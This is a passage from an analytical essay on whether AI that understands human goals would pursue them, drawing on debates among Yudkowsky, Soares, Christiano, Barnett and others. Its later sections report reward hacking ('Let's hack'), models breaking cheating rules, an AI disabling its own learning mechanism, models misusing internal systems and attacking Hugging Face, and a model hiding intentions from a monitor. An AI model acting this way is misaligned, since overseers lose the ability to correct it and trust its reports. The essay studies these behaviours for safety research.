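Alexander Kruel, a blogger who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, argued in 2013 that an AI able to take over the world could also work out what its makers meant by an instruction. Taking over the world, he wrote, would require hitting many small targets in a very large and unstructured space of possibilities. He considered getting an exact meaning from a vague request a large part of general intelligence, so the AI's makers would have to put in extra work to stop it from using its intelligence on that one problem. He saw the same trend in existing software, where compilers need very precise input but Apple's Siri copes with ordinary speech.

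In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, the AI researcher Richard Loosemore criticised a familiar scenario in which people tell a machine to make everyone happy and it puts them all on a dopamine drip. He considered such a machine logically incoherent. In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, Sotala explains this point with a programmer who tests an AI on harder and harder instructions. A machine that ignored enough context to choose the drip would have failed long before anyone asked it to make people happy, perhaps by writing a sonnet when told to put a red block on a green one.

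Kruel compared understanding people with taking over the world, and Loosemore compared it with general competence. If we substitute nanotechnology, the argument becomes that a system able to invent assemblers should easily understand a smoker. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* makes the most explicit comparison with nanotechnology, and it suggests the opposite. It describes a machine that might invent and deploy nanotechnology while modelling human minds only in very limited ways, or not at all.

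Kruel and Loosemore also drew conclusions about what a machine would do with its understanding, which is a separate question. Rob Bensinger, defending the opposite view on LessWrong, replied to Kruel that a programmer who can hit one small target won't necessarily hit every other small target that matters.

### Why goals might be easier

A system can read millions of existing requests, complaints, apologies and thank-you notes to find evidence about human goals. It has no reports from factories run by molecular assemblers, because no physicist has ever built an assembler. Ordinary people also already understand one another's requests every day.

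Sotala once believed that human values were so complex that they would be extremely hard for machines to learn. He still thinks they are complex, but now considers this less of an obstacle, because learning algorithms turned out to pick up complexity as a by-product. For example, a program that only had to judge whether English sentences were valid built an internal representation that captured many regularities of the world. He now defends what he calls the *weak difficulty thesis*, that human values are harder to learn and internalise than most other concepts. This could be true even if human values are much easier to learn than the design of an assembler.

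The first chatbots gave his optimism some support. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters on human demonstrations and ratings. People preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times larger that hadn't received this training. On the everyday requests the raters judged, a modest amount of human feedback helped more than making the model far larger.

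Beren Millidge, an AI researcher with a background in neuroscience, argues more generally in his 2024 essay *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities* that judging outcomes is much easier than achieving them. A smoker knows at once that she wants to wake up calm, healthy and free of cravings, but she may spend 20 years failing to achieve this. Young children know when they haven't got what they wanted long before they can do much about it. Checking a mathematical proof is usually easier than finding one. Millidge adds that the reward models developers use to train chatbots are often small additions to a much larger system, and that they work well without much effort.

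The argument is strong where an outcome is easy to see and understand. It is weaker when a bad outcome looks good. For example, a confident but wrong medical answer can fool a lay judge. A plan for reorganising an economy with nanotechnology would be even harder to judge, because a skilled forecaster might need years to work out its good and bad consequences.

Millidge's partial answer is that a machine that is unsure whether an outcome is good can treat it as bad, and will usually do fine. It has no equally safe policy when it is unsure how to build something, because pessimistic guesses don't produce a working assembler. Treating uncertain outcomes as bad is sensible when booking appointments or finding a pharmacy. But a machine that followed this policy strictly would reject nearly everything that nanotechnology makes newly possible, so someone would still have to tell it which of those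 new things people want.

### What corrects a mistake

Engineers usually discover design mistakes by building the design, which may be slow in nanotechnology. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that even a machine much cleverer than people would need good laboratories, many experiments and a series of failed prototypes. An experienced engineer can often get a new circuit board to work first time because it combines parts whose behaviour other people have already measured thoroughly. Engineers have no comparable set of parts for nanomachines.

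The machine couldn't replace the experiments with calculations, either. Known physical laws probably cover everything a nanobot does, but exact calculations for large systems take far too long, so chemists use approximations. In the most popular one, density functional theory, computing time typically grows with the cube of the system's size, so a system ten times larger takes about 1,000 times as long. The simpler versions also handle weak attractions between neighbouring molecules badly, and those attractions matter a lot when small parts slide past one another. Designers have to test such approximations against measurements before trusting them.

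Yudkowsky replied that this style of reasoning would have failed badly in 2008, when people told him that even a superintelligence couldn't work out how proteins fold. He considered protein folding the hardest step on the way to nanotechnology, and claimed only that a superintelligence could solve it for specially chosen proteins. AlphaFold 2, a program without general intelligence, later learned to predict the shapes of natural proteins.

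AlphaFold 2's success is a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure what a clever machine can't calculate. But it learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that experimenters had measured over several decades, and no comparable collection exists for diamond machinery. Its predictions are also still uncertain for parts of many proteins. A designer could work around some of these gaps in knowledge by choosing structures that would work despite them. Drexler points out in *Radical Abundance* that engineers built bridges long before anyone could calculate the stresses in them. Even today, engineers look up the strength of a particular grade of steel in a table, or pull on a sample until it breaks, rather than calculating it.

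Nobody can test an account of what is good the way they test a material, by pulling on it until it breaks. In 2022 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both argued that an AI's capabilities will generalise further than its alignment. By alignment they mean its having the goals its makers intended. False beliefs cause failures in every field, so a machine that learns to correct its beliefs in one field gets better at correcting them in others. A machine that is wrong about how stiff diamond is will find out when its parts bend. But if it wrongly believes that the smoker wants to smoke, she will keep buying cigarettes as it predicted, and it will see no sign of its mistake.

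In a discussion with Christiano under Arbital's article, Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with ten barrels that a person can look inside but an AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The tenth contains white balls. The AI reasonably predicts "red" from the first nine answers, and the person is appalled. The barrels' contents stand for judgements about values that earlier judgements don't settle, so reasoning better about the first nine wouldn't have helped.

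For most everyday requests, however, somebody does check the result. If an assistant books Thursday instead of Tuesday, the user complains within the hour. When a Minecraft player broke one or two extra blocks on a wall, AssistanceZero learned to remove the other extra blocks. Asking a person a question takes seconds and little effort, while a nanotechnology experiment may take a team months to set up. Feedback about narrow goals is therefore better than feedback about molecular assemblers.

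Someone can predict people's behaviour well and still explain it wrongly. Sotala tells of a person with strong psychopathic traits who believed until quite late in life that people cried and showed anguish as a deliberate social strategy. This person was charming and socially successful, because treating everyone as a manipulative player in a game predicted their behaviour well enough. The person discovered the mistake only when a romantic partner was crying in their arms. This is a single anecdote, but years of successful dealings with other people had not corrected this person's error.

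### A machine that doesn't think about minds

The argument that an AI able to invent nanotechnology could also understand people assumes that one ability comes with the other. Yudkowsky has considered building an AI with only the first. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes a "genie", an AI that carries out limited orders, whose makers stop it from modelling minds in more detail than a short list of approved models allows. It would be "behaviorist" because it considers how people behave without looking into their thoughts. It could still be extremely good with materials and technology.

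The restriction should remove several dangers. A machine that doesn't understand its programmers can't easily manipulate them, and it is unlikely to model people in such detail that the models become conscious and suffer. Yudkowsky has more recently suggested adding an alarm that goes off if a machine designing nanotechnology starts thinking about minds at all. The alarm would show that the project's safety assumptions had failed, and the developers should then shut the whole project down. He thinks even this approach would probably fail, but that it has better odds than using AIs to monitor one another.

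Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, two AI safety researchers, made a related case in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They were particularly interested in checking a machine's work independently. Suppose a machine designs a water filter and people inspect it. If the machine has learned what impresses inspectors, it may produce a bad filter that looks good to them. If it knows nothing about inspectors, a bad filter would look good only by luck, so their approval is better evidence that the filter works.

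Critics reply that nobody can plan a world-changing technology without thinking about people. Patients have to be willing to take a new medicine. A machine that removes carbon dioxide from the air needs land, money and the consent of governments. The technical work also involves people. Some published experiments are wrong because the scientists were careless, in a hurry to publish or dishonest, so an AI would benefit from a model of scientists when judging which results to trust.

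Arbital's article acknowledges that, under this restriction, the machine's makers would need a reliable way to notice every time it began to model a human, or anything that humans partly affect. Human monitors would have to approve each new subject involving people, even if the machine proposed one every second. The article also accepts that the restriction would rule out many obvious ways of teaching a machine what people value.

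A machine might do the hardest technical part of nanotechnology without understanding people, because engineers could divide the work. People could choose the product, decide which papers to trust and negotiate with governments, while the machine solved the chemistry. AlphaFold 2, for example, predicts the shape of a protein without any model of what people want. But the critics are right about complete plans, since a machine probably couldn't carry out the whole project without understanding people.

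Christiano objected that nobody would choose to build a machine that is kept from thinking about people. In his comments on the article, he said he would be shocked if people accepted such a large loss of usefulness for safety. He also doubted that the restriction would make the problem much easier. He argued that if a machine is safe only until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble anyway. This supports Kruel's expectation in practice, because the machines that companies want to sell have to deal with customers. The first system to invent an assembler will therefore probably have learned a great deal about people too.

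### How much error each task can tolerate

Yudkowsky has compared building a safe superhuman machine to building a space shuttle that will explode if one rubber seal is at the wrong temperature. Christiano expects most errors about people to be less harmful, because a machine that slightly misjudges what its user wants will do something slightly unwelcome, and the user can complain.

Christiano supported this with a thought experiment about a machine that behaves safely as long as it consults people. A modified version usually predicts what the person would say and acts on the prediction, and only occasionally asks. The new machine should cause a catastrophe only if the old one would have, or if it mispredicts the person. The predictions that prevent the worst outcomes are easy. For example, predicting that a user won't give an order that leads to her own death doesn't require a subtle theory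 of human values.

Yudkowsky mostly accepted the logic, if "good enough" predictions meant accurate ones. But he worried about small omissions that add up. Suppose a person raises some vital objection in about one conversation in 100. Over 1,000 conversations, the person would object about ten times, but a machine that always predicts the most likely response would never predict the objection, even though each of its predictions is reasonable. Drawing predictions at random, in proportion to their probability, would fix this particular failure, but the machine would still need an accurate probability for something it has rarely seen.

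Errors also become more serious when a machine searches through many options for the one with the highest score. Suppose it has 1,000 plans to choose from, each with a true value V drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The machine has only a score for each plan, V + E, where the error E is independent of V and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

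The best of 1,000 plans has an average true value of about 3.24. The highest score averages 3.24 × √(1 + σ²), because errors spread the scores out. Given a plan's score, the best estimate of its true value is that score divided by 1 + σ². Putting these together,

average true value of the chosen plan = 3.24 / √(1 + σ²)

| Standard deviation of the error | Average score of the chosen plan | Average true value |
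|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 10.3 | 1.0 |

With the largest errors, the plan the machine picks has an excellent score but is actually only fairly good. It is still better than a random plan, which would be worth 0 on average. A nanotechnologist who uses an unreliable simulation to pick the best of 1,000 designs has the same problem, but she can build and test a few of them. If she accurately tests the ten designs with the highest scores and keeps the best, its true value averages about 2.3, even with σ at 3. That is about what she would get without testing if the simulation's errors were a third as large.

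The smoker can do something similar with nicotine patches by trying several and keeping the one that suits her. But she can't try out ten different lives, and if a plan would also change her tastes, her opinion afterwards may not be a fair test of it.

Normal distributions may understate the problem, because they make very large errors extremely rare. Suppose the machine scores almost every plan perfectly, but one plan in 1,000 has a hidden flaw. Each flawed plan scores 20, higher than any sound plan, but its true value is −100.

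| Plans searched | Chance that at least one is flawed | Average true value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 10% | −7.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −62 |

Here a harder search produces worse results, even though the scores are right 99.9% of the time. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* describes an extreme version, in which a search through every possible future would eventually reach terrible worlds that meet all the stated criteria for a good one. An unrestricted search would find these worlds even if nobody designed them as traps. Asking people to inspect the winning world might not help, because it could be attractive enough to win them over.

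Researchers have measured a milder form of the problem in the reward models that train chatbots. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI (2022) had one large reward model play the part of the human judge, so that they always knew the "true" score. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements and then used those to choose among a language model's answers. Up to a point, stronger selection raised the true score. Beyond that point the smaller model's score kept rising while the true score fell. For picking the best of n answers, they fitted the curve

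true score = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selection has shifted the answers from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The true score is highest at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at d = α/β. Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4, and the best of a million gives about 3.6. Larger reward models, and ones trained on more judgements, allowed more selection before the true score began to fall.

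Researchers have since looked for ways to delay this. Thomas Coste and colleagues (2023) trained several reward models and chose answers that all of them rated well. This almost eliminated the decline in their tests of picking the best of n answers. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that using several reward models helps but doesn't solve the problem, because the models often make the same mistakes. For example, if the models are trained on ratings from people who all trust a confident tone, they will all score the confident wrong answer highest.

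In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso examined how rare, very large errors in a reward model affect the chatbot trained on it. A common safeguard is to penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour. They proved that if large errors are rare enough and independent of true value, relaxing this penalty leads to steadily better results. If large errors are common enough, the chatbot can earn an enormous reward while being no more useful than it was before training. Large errors seemed to be rare enough in the reward models they tested. That is reassuring about today's chatbots, but it is weak evidence about a machine searching through plans that no person has ever judged.

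### Which came first

If understanding people were part of every serious technical ability, machines should have learned it by the time they achieved their most impressive technical feats. Whether they did depends on the kind of machine.

AlphaFold 2 won an international protein-prediction contest in November 2020, more than a year before Ouyang and colleagues showed that people preferred their small instruction-following model. AlphaFold 2 specialised in predicting protein structures and learned nothing about people. This supports Arbital's claim that technical and social understanding can develop separately.

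General language models could get the gist of a request years before they could do research mathematics. By 2023, GPT-4 understood hints about as well as people did but still struggled with hard mathematics competitions. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. In January 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI tools had solved Problem 728 on a well-known list of Paul Erdős's questions more or less on their own, after some feedback on a first attempt. AI tools have since produced harder results.

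Molecular design has also advanced quickly. In September 2025, researchers from the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used Evo, a language model trained on DNA, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built and tested about 300 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses. These viruses need a living cell to copy them, so they are far from Drexler's assemblers. But they are new molecular machines, and designing them did not require understanding minds.

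Feedback helps explain this record. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so a system can practise on millions of problems and always find out whether it succeeded. The virus designers had to test their designs in the laboratory to learn which 5% worked. Users could tell immediately whether a chatbot had understood them. Developers have no comparable way to tell whether a machine has understood what a person would want on reflection, so nobody can say whether any machine has reached that milestone.

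| | Molecular nanotechnology | Narrow goals | Ambitious goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Many measurements of natural molecules, very few of the proposed machines | Vast records of people making requests and reacting to the results | Plenty of moral argument, but people are unsure and contradict themselves |
| Feedback | Experiments expose bad designs, slowly and expensively | Users can correct mistakes in seconds | No agreed test |
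| Tolerance of error | Low inside each part, though most failed prototypes do little harm | Usually high, because people can undo mistakes | Possibly very low, if a powerful machine searches widely and nobody can check |
| Order of arrival | Not yet | Largely achieved by 2023 in general language models | Unknown |

### Narrow goals and ambitious goals

Understanding narrow human goals has proved easier than building nanotechnology, as some people expected. Language models can already understand many of these goals, while no laboratory has built a molecular assembler. A specialized system such as AlphaFold 2 can work without understanding such goals, but a general system that could run a whole nanotechnology project would almost certainly understand that a user who calls the room stuffy wants a window open.

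Yudkowsky thought it might be a lot easier to get a cautious machine to make a burrito with few side effects than to get it to predict what people would think about the long-term effects of machines making burritos. He gave a more than 50% chance that a machine that works out and pursues the long-term good by itself would be much harder to build safely than one that carries out limited tasks under supervision. He didn't think the supervised machine would be easy, and Arbital describes the move to it as a change from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

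For ambitious goals, the comparison with nanotechnology mostly fails to help the optimists. Yudkowsky suggested that a machine might predict a programmer's answers in every case if it could examine the programmer's brain with the precision of molecular nanotechnology. On that view, nanotechnology comes first, as a tool for understanding people. Even a perfect prediction of the smoker's answers would not show which of them express what she wants.

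A machine may also find it hard to follow where human values are heading, because it doesn't share the needs that shape them. Sotala discusses a reader's example in which human morality may be moving slowly towards giving animals more weight, held back by people's enjoyment of meat. A machine that started with similar values but didn't eat might move much faster and end up valuing a cow's life as highly as a person's. It could try to correct for this by modelling human appetites, but it would then have to decide whether appetite distorts people's judgement about cows or is part of what they value, and no experiment on cows or people will settle that.

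Nobody knows how hard nanotechnology is, so this doesn't show that ambitious goals are harder. Diamond assemblers may turn out to be impossible, and people may one day agree on a reasonable way to decide what someone wants on reflection. But if a machine succeeded at building with molecules, its makers would learn little from that about whether it had correctly understood what the smoker wants.

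## Would a system that understands human goals act on them?

A machine that worked out what the smoker wants would not necessarily help her. The tobacco company also understood her when it timed its vouchers for the hour when she was most likely to give in. Researchers disagree about how far this gap between understanding someone's goals and caring about them applies to machines. For years they had only thought experiments, but they can now study real cases in recent AI models.

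### Knowing without caring

In his 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, Rob Bensinger imagines someone who summons a superintelligence, wishes for it to fulfil his values, and ends up in a heap of ashes. The machine was powerful enough to grant the wish, and nobody built it to hate him. Bensinger's explanation is that it understood him perfectly well but had other aims.

His argument depends on the order of events. Programmers have to give a machine its goals while it is still simple, when neither they nor the machine can say exactly what people want. The machine then becomes far more capable and may understand its makers better than they understand themselves, but it uses its existing goals to decide what to do with that understanding. If those goals are slightly wrong, the machine can know that its makers would want to change them and still have no reason to let them. An instruction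 such as "adopt the right goals once you're clever enough to know them" doesn't solve this, because the programmers would have to define "the right goals" in terms the simple machine can already use.

In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) compares a machine that understands human goals but doesn't act on them to people who use contraception. They may know that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction, but they don't conclude that contraception is wrong.

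Soares also explains how a machine that learns its goals from labelled examples could resist further training. Suppose its examples so far have led it to rate a world full of mechanical figures acting happy at 10, and a world of happy people at 6. It predicts that more examples would correct these ratings and lead it to produce happy people. Continuing to learn therefore leads to a world it currently rates at 6, while disabling its learning mechanism leads to one it rates at 10, so it disables the mechanism. Its designers would have to make it give that action a low rating from the start, and Soares knew of no complete proposal for doing so.

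The contraception example shows that a system can understand a goal without caring about it, but it is weaker evidence that AI developers will build such a system. For nearly all of human history nobody had the concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection couldn't favour people who cared about it. Developers who train a chatbot start with a language model that already has a concept of what a user means.

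### Training on what a system already understands

The opposing view is based on that difference. Bensinger assumed that programmers would have to set the goals before the machine understood people. Language models learn about people first, by predicting text, and developers then train them to behave well. If Wentworth is right that models pick up a concept of what people want, training may only have to connect a model's behaviour to that concept. A commenter on a 2023 post about these arguments pointed out that developers even build reward models from the language model itself. The reward model should therefore contain whatever the language model has learned about human preferences.

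As a rough calculation, suppose a full description of what people want takes a million bits. If a model already has a million concepts, and one of them is "what this user wants", then picking out that concept takes only log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits. In principle, 20 well-chosen yes-or-no examples could identify it.

But "what a rater would approve of" may be another of the million concepts, and picking it out also takes about 20 bits. As another commenter put it, what matters is how simple the intended goal is compared with its rivals, given everything the model already knows. Better understanding makes the right goal easier to specify, along with many wrong ones. Developers can distinguish the right goal from some of the wrong ones with examples that would score differently under each, such as a medical answer that impresses laypeople but that a specialist has marked as wrong. They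 can't do this for plans that no specialist can check.

Bensinger relied on Yudkowsky and Soares's 2022 argument that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad preferences. A commenter replied that training can punish both. If half of the training examples reward good conduct, a model is penalised as much for behaving badly as for getting facts wrong. Training can also teach finer distinctions as the model improves. For example, a model that has learned never to lie can then learn that it may lie to protect someone from a murderer.

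Bensinger answered with the example of a machine whose developers want it to make as much diamond as possible. Suppose it instead acquires the goal of calculating digits of pi, but believes that making diamonds is the best way to achieve this, perhaps because it has worked out what its programmers want. It would make diamonds throughout training and score perfectly, so training on its behaviour would not correct its goal.

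A machine could hide a wrong goal, but training would have to produce that goal first, and developers have a lot of control over what training rewards.

### The dispute over GPT-4

GPT-4's release in 2023 started an argument about what the earlier warnings had been. AI researcher Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, said that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger should now expect the problem to be easier than they had thought. He didn't accuse them of believing that a superintelligence would fail to understand people. He distinguished three things that an AI project might achieve:

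- The machine understands human values somewhere inside, though it might lie about them or stay silent.
- People have an explicit function that they can ask how good or bad any outcome is.
- A machine cares about what that function recommends.

Barnett argued that all three men had expected it to be hard both to get the explicit function and to make a system care about human values. In a 2017 talk, Soares used as an example the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. GPT-4, by contrast, usually did what people meant and gave sensible answers to moral questions. Barnett concluded that it was probably on the way to providing a function about as good as an ordinary person's judgement. He did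 not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

In the comments on Barnett's post, Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. The warnings were about getting human values into a machine's preferences, not its predictions. He said good predictions help with this only as much as smooth ball bearings would help someone build a perpetual motion machine. He said the complexity of human wishes mattered because it makes the target for those preferences larger and more intricate, so there is more to get wrong.

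Soares thought the hard part of specifying values was finding concepts that stay good when a powerful machine pursues them as far as it can. He thought ordinary people can't do that directly, so it isn't enough for a machine to match their answers to moral questions. Bensinger admitted that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to understand language so well so early. But he said their institute, MIRI, had always seen the main problem as aiming a superintelligence reliably at any goal at all.

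Soares's 2015 paper partly supports both sides. Soares clearly states that a machine able to work out its makers' intentions won't necessarily act on them, so this argument wasn't invented as an excuse after GPT-4. But most of the paper is about how a machine could learn what is valuable in the first place, which he treats as an unsolved problem. Barnett is right that language models have made real progress on a less demanding version of that problem.

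Participants disagreed about how much that progress helps. One imagined an optimist saying that a programmer can now specify human values in a few words, by telling a machine to call GPT and ask what's good. A sceptic answered that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is just as short. Others objected that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the situation, while a language model inside the machine could share everything the machine knows. The objection is fair, but sharing that knowledge would make the model's advice better informed without making the machine follow it.

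### What each side would accept as evidence

Barnett was willing to bet on his view. He asked his opponents to name a kind of moral judgement that people could make and that models still couldn't make by, say, 2028. He would count a list of such failures as evidence against his view, and he treats a model that reliably follows instructions as intended as evidence of progress.

Soares proposed a test in which developers train a model only on text written before 1990 and ask it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect upcoming models to give the indirect answers that later researchers proposed, such as having the machine work out what people would want if they knew more. He would treat even a success as only partial evidence, because recognising that people need such an approach is different from carrying it out correctly. Bensinger wanted a specific method that used language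 understanding to solve a large part of the problem.

Vojta Kovarik, who agreed with Yudkowsky about what the warnings had meant, thought current models already cared about people's preferences to some extent. He thought the difficulty was getting powerful systems to care *robustly*, which means that they care about nothing else, extend that care correctly to new situations, and keep it under strong optimisation. He would become more optimistic if developers could, without adding separate filters, stop users from talking models into breaking their rules.

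Another participant asked how anyone could know that a model predicts human preferences without sharing them. This is the easy goal inference problem again, with the machine as the demonstrator. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to a chatbot's policy as much as to the smoker's, so behaviour alone can't show whether a model's goals are good or bad. Researchers do have some advantages with a model, because they can run it thousands of times in slightly different situations, change what it believes, and examine its internal calculations.

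### The 2025 restatement

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?*, part of the book's online supplement, they describe an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might come to prefer smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks. Any of these preferences would produce a red barn in training, but they could lead to very different behaviour in a much cleverer machine. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares compared this to the human taste for sugar and fat, which led our ancestors to eat healthily before foods like Oreos existed.

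The supplement also considers whether training on human data makes AIs more likely to care about human concepts, and answers, "Yes, but this doesn't help much." It compares this to monkeys at typewriters, which are far more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet* than all of Shakespeare, but still won't produce that act. The comparison assumes much of what is in dispute, because monkeys type at random and nobody corrects them, whereas training corrects a model millions of times.

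The barn example is harder to answer, since it relies only on the fact that several motives fit the same behaviour. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* adds that partly good values wouldn't secure a partly good future, because people would flourish in a world reshaped by a superintelligence only if the outcome it most prefers included flourishing people. A machine that valued friendly conversation, for instance, might get more of it from other machines than from us. That conclusion depends on one machine gaining enough power to reshape the world as it likes, and nobody has tested it on a system anywhere near that powerful.

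### Models that game their tests

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way that the people who set the task didn't intend. In an early example, a program steered a boat in circles to collect bonuses instead of finishing a race. Zech and colleagues (2018) found that image classifiers trained to detect pneumonia had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more cases. These are failures of understanding, since none of these programs had any concept of what its makers wanted.

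Language models do have such a concept, so their failures are harder to interpret. If a model can't describe what the user wanted, it probably didn't understand. If it describes the user's wishes and then acts against them, the failure looks like one of motivation. If it recognises the problem only when asked afterwards, either explanation is possible, because it may not have considered the question while working.

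*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects many recent cases. Rogero works at MIRI, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, so the selection comes from one side of the argument, though most of the findings come from developers and independent testers. During training, one OpenAI model described in its written reasoning a shortcut that would pass the tests without doing the work, and concluded, "Let's hack." Rogero also reports that models sometimes break explicit instructions not to cheat while mentioning those instructions in their reasoning. That is a failure of motivation, if the written reasoning reflects what the model was doing.

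*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* compared five models in four scenarios adapted from earlier tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Palisade Research. OpenAI's o3 exploited the tasks by far the most, often even when the instructions told it not to. This also suggests a problem of motivation, but the judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was one of the five models tested and was rated among the better behaved.

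An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research separates the explanations more carefully. Højmark and colleagues (2026) gave o3 extra training that changed its beliefs about what users and developers wanted and what the grading program would reward, then tested it on tasks where the two conflicted. According to Rogero, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as its original training progressed. Ignorance of people's wishes explains this poorly, because the researchers had supplied that information, so the experiment is the clearest evidence of failed motivation in the group.

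Other cases are ambiguous. The software company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of programming problems. The reviewing model judged that 63% of the successful solutions had come from retrieving a known answer. Retrieving answers ruins the test, but a programmer fixing a bug at work would be foolish not to look for an existing fix, and Claude may not have understood that doing so was forbidden. Kunvar Thaman found that models gave an explicit rationale in 72% of reward-hacking episodes, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Those models might have misunderstood the task or found an excuse for breaking the rules, and the rationale alone doesn't show which.

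More capable models do not consistently cheat less, as we would expect if better understanding removed most of the difficulty. Cursor found that more capable models generally cheated more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* also found generally more cheating in more capable models, except among Claude models, while *SpecBench* found less. More capable models may understand the rules better, but they also find more ways to get around them.

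### Agents that went too far

In 2026 some models went beyond gaming a score and acted outside the limits of their tests. Rogero describes how OpenAI's models misused one of the company's internal systems for over two months during training, at first to exchange messages. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July, then fixed the weaknesses it had found and continued training. Days later the models found another way to communicate, and then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests.

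According to Rogero, the models were apparently trying to cheat on their assigned tests. Systems able to do this very likely knew that OpenAI would object, which suggests that the problem was mainly their motivation. Training probably contributed, because the models had kept learning while their earlier misconduct was succeeding.

Anthropic's case is harder to classify. In July the company published its own investigation of three real-world incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. Rogero cites it and the OpenAI incident when he warns that models can escalate to attacks on internal systems and other organisations' infrastructure. An attack alone doesn't show whether the model mistook a real company for part of an exercise or recognised the company and continued, which would be a worse problem.

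METR's *Progress Report* (2026) studies models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concludes that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. METR was judging what the agents could have done.

### Training that improves behaviour

Developers can also point to cases where training clearly helped. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) gave a language model a short list of written principles. The model used them to criticise and revise its own answers, then judged which of two answers followed them better. The researchers used those judgements as the reward for further training. Human raters found the resulting assistant about as helpful as one trained on human feedback, and less harmful. This is close to what the optimists propose, since the model was trained to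 follow the principles as it understood them. The result shows that understanding can improve conduct, at least in conversation, but not why the assistant behaves better.

In a later Anthropic study, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that when a model learned to cheat on programming tasks, it also became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats, but it persisted in more complex tasks. The model could evidently behave well, so simple ignorance is an unlikely explanation for the remaining misbehaviour. The results don't rule out, however, that it learned the standards of polite conversation without learning that they applied elsewhere.

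The team had more success with *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat on those tasks, but it is much less likely to misbehave in other ways. Researchers don't yet understand why this works. One possible explanation is that a model learns to ignore what people want when it cheats without permission, but is still following instructions if it has been told it may cheat. If that is right, a model's understanding of a situation affects which motives it learns from it, which is encouraging for the optimists.

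Penalising bad intentions directly can backfire. When Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a model to avoid reasoning that a monitor would flag as cheating, it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating, so its motivation apparently hadn't improved.

Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2025) trained o3 to read and reason about written rules against secretly breaking instructions or withholding information. In a range of tests unlike those in training, the model then acted covertly in 0.4% of cases, down from 13%. But it often remarked in its reasoning that it was probably being tested, and the researchers showed that this awareness made it behave better, so they couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from a stronger commitment to the rules. A model that helped the smoker only when it suspected a test would get the same score as one that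 always helped her.
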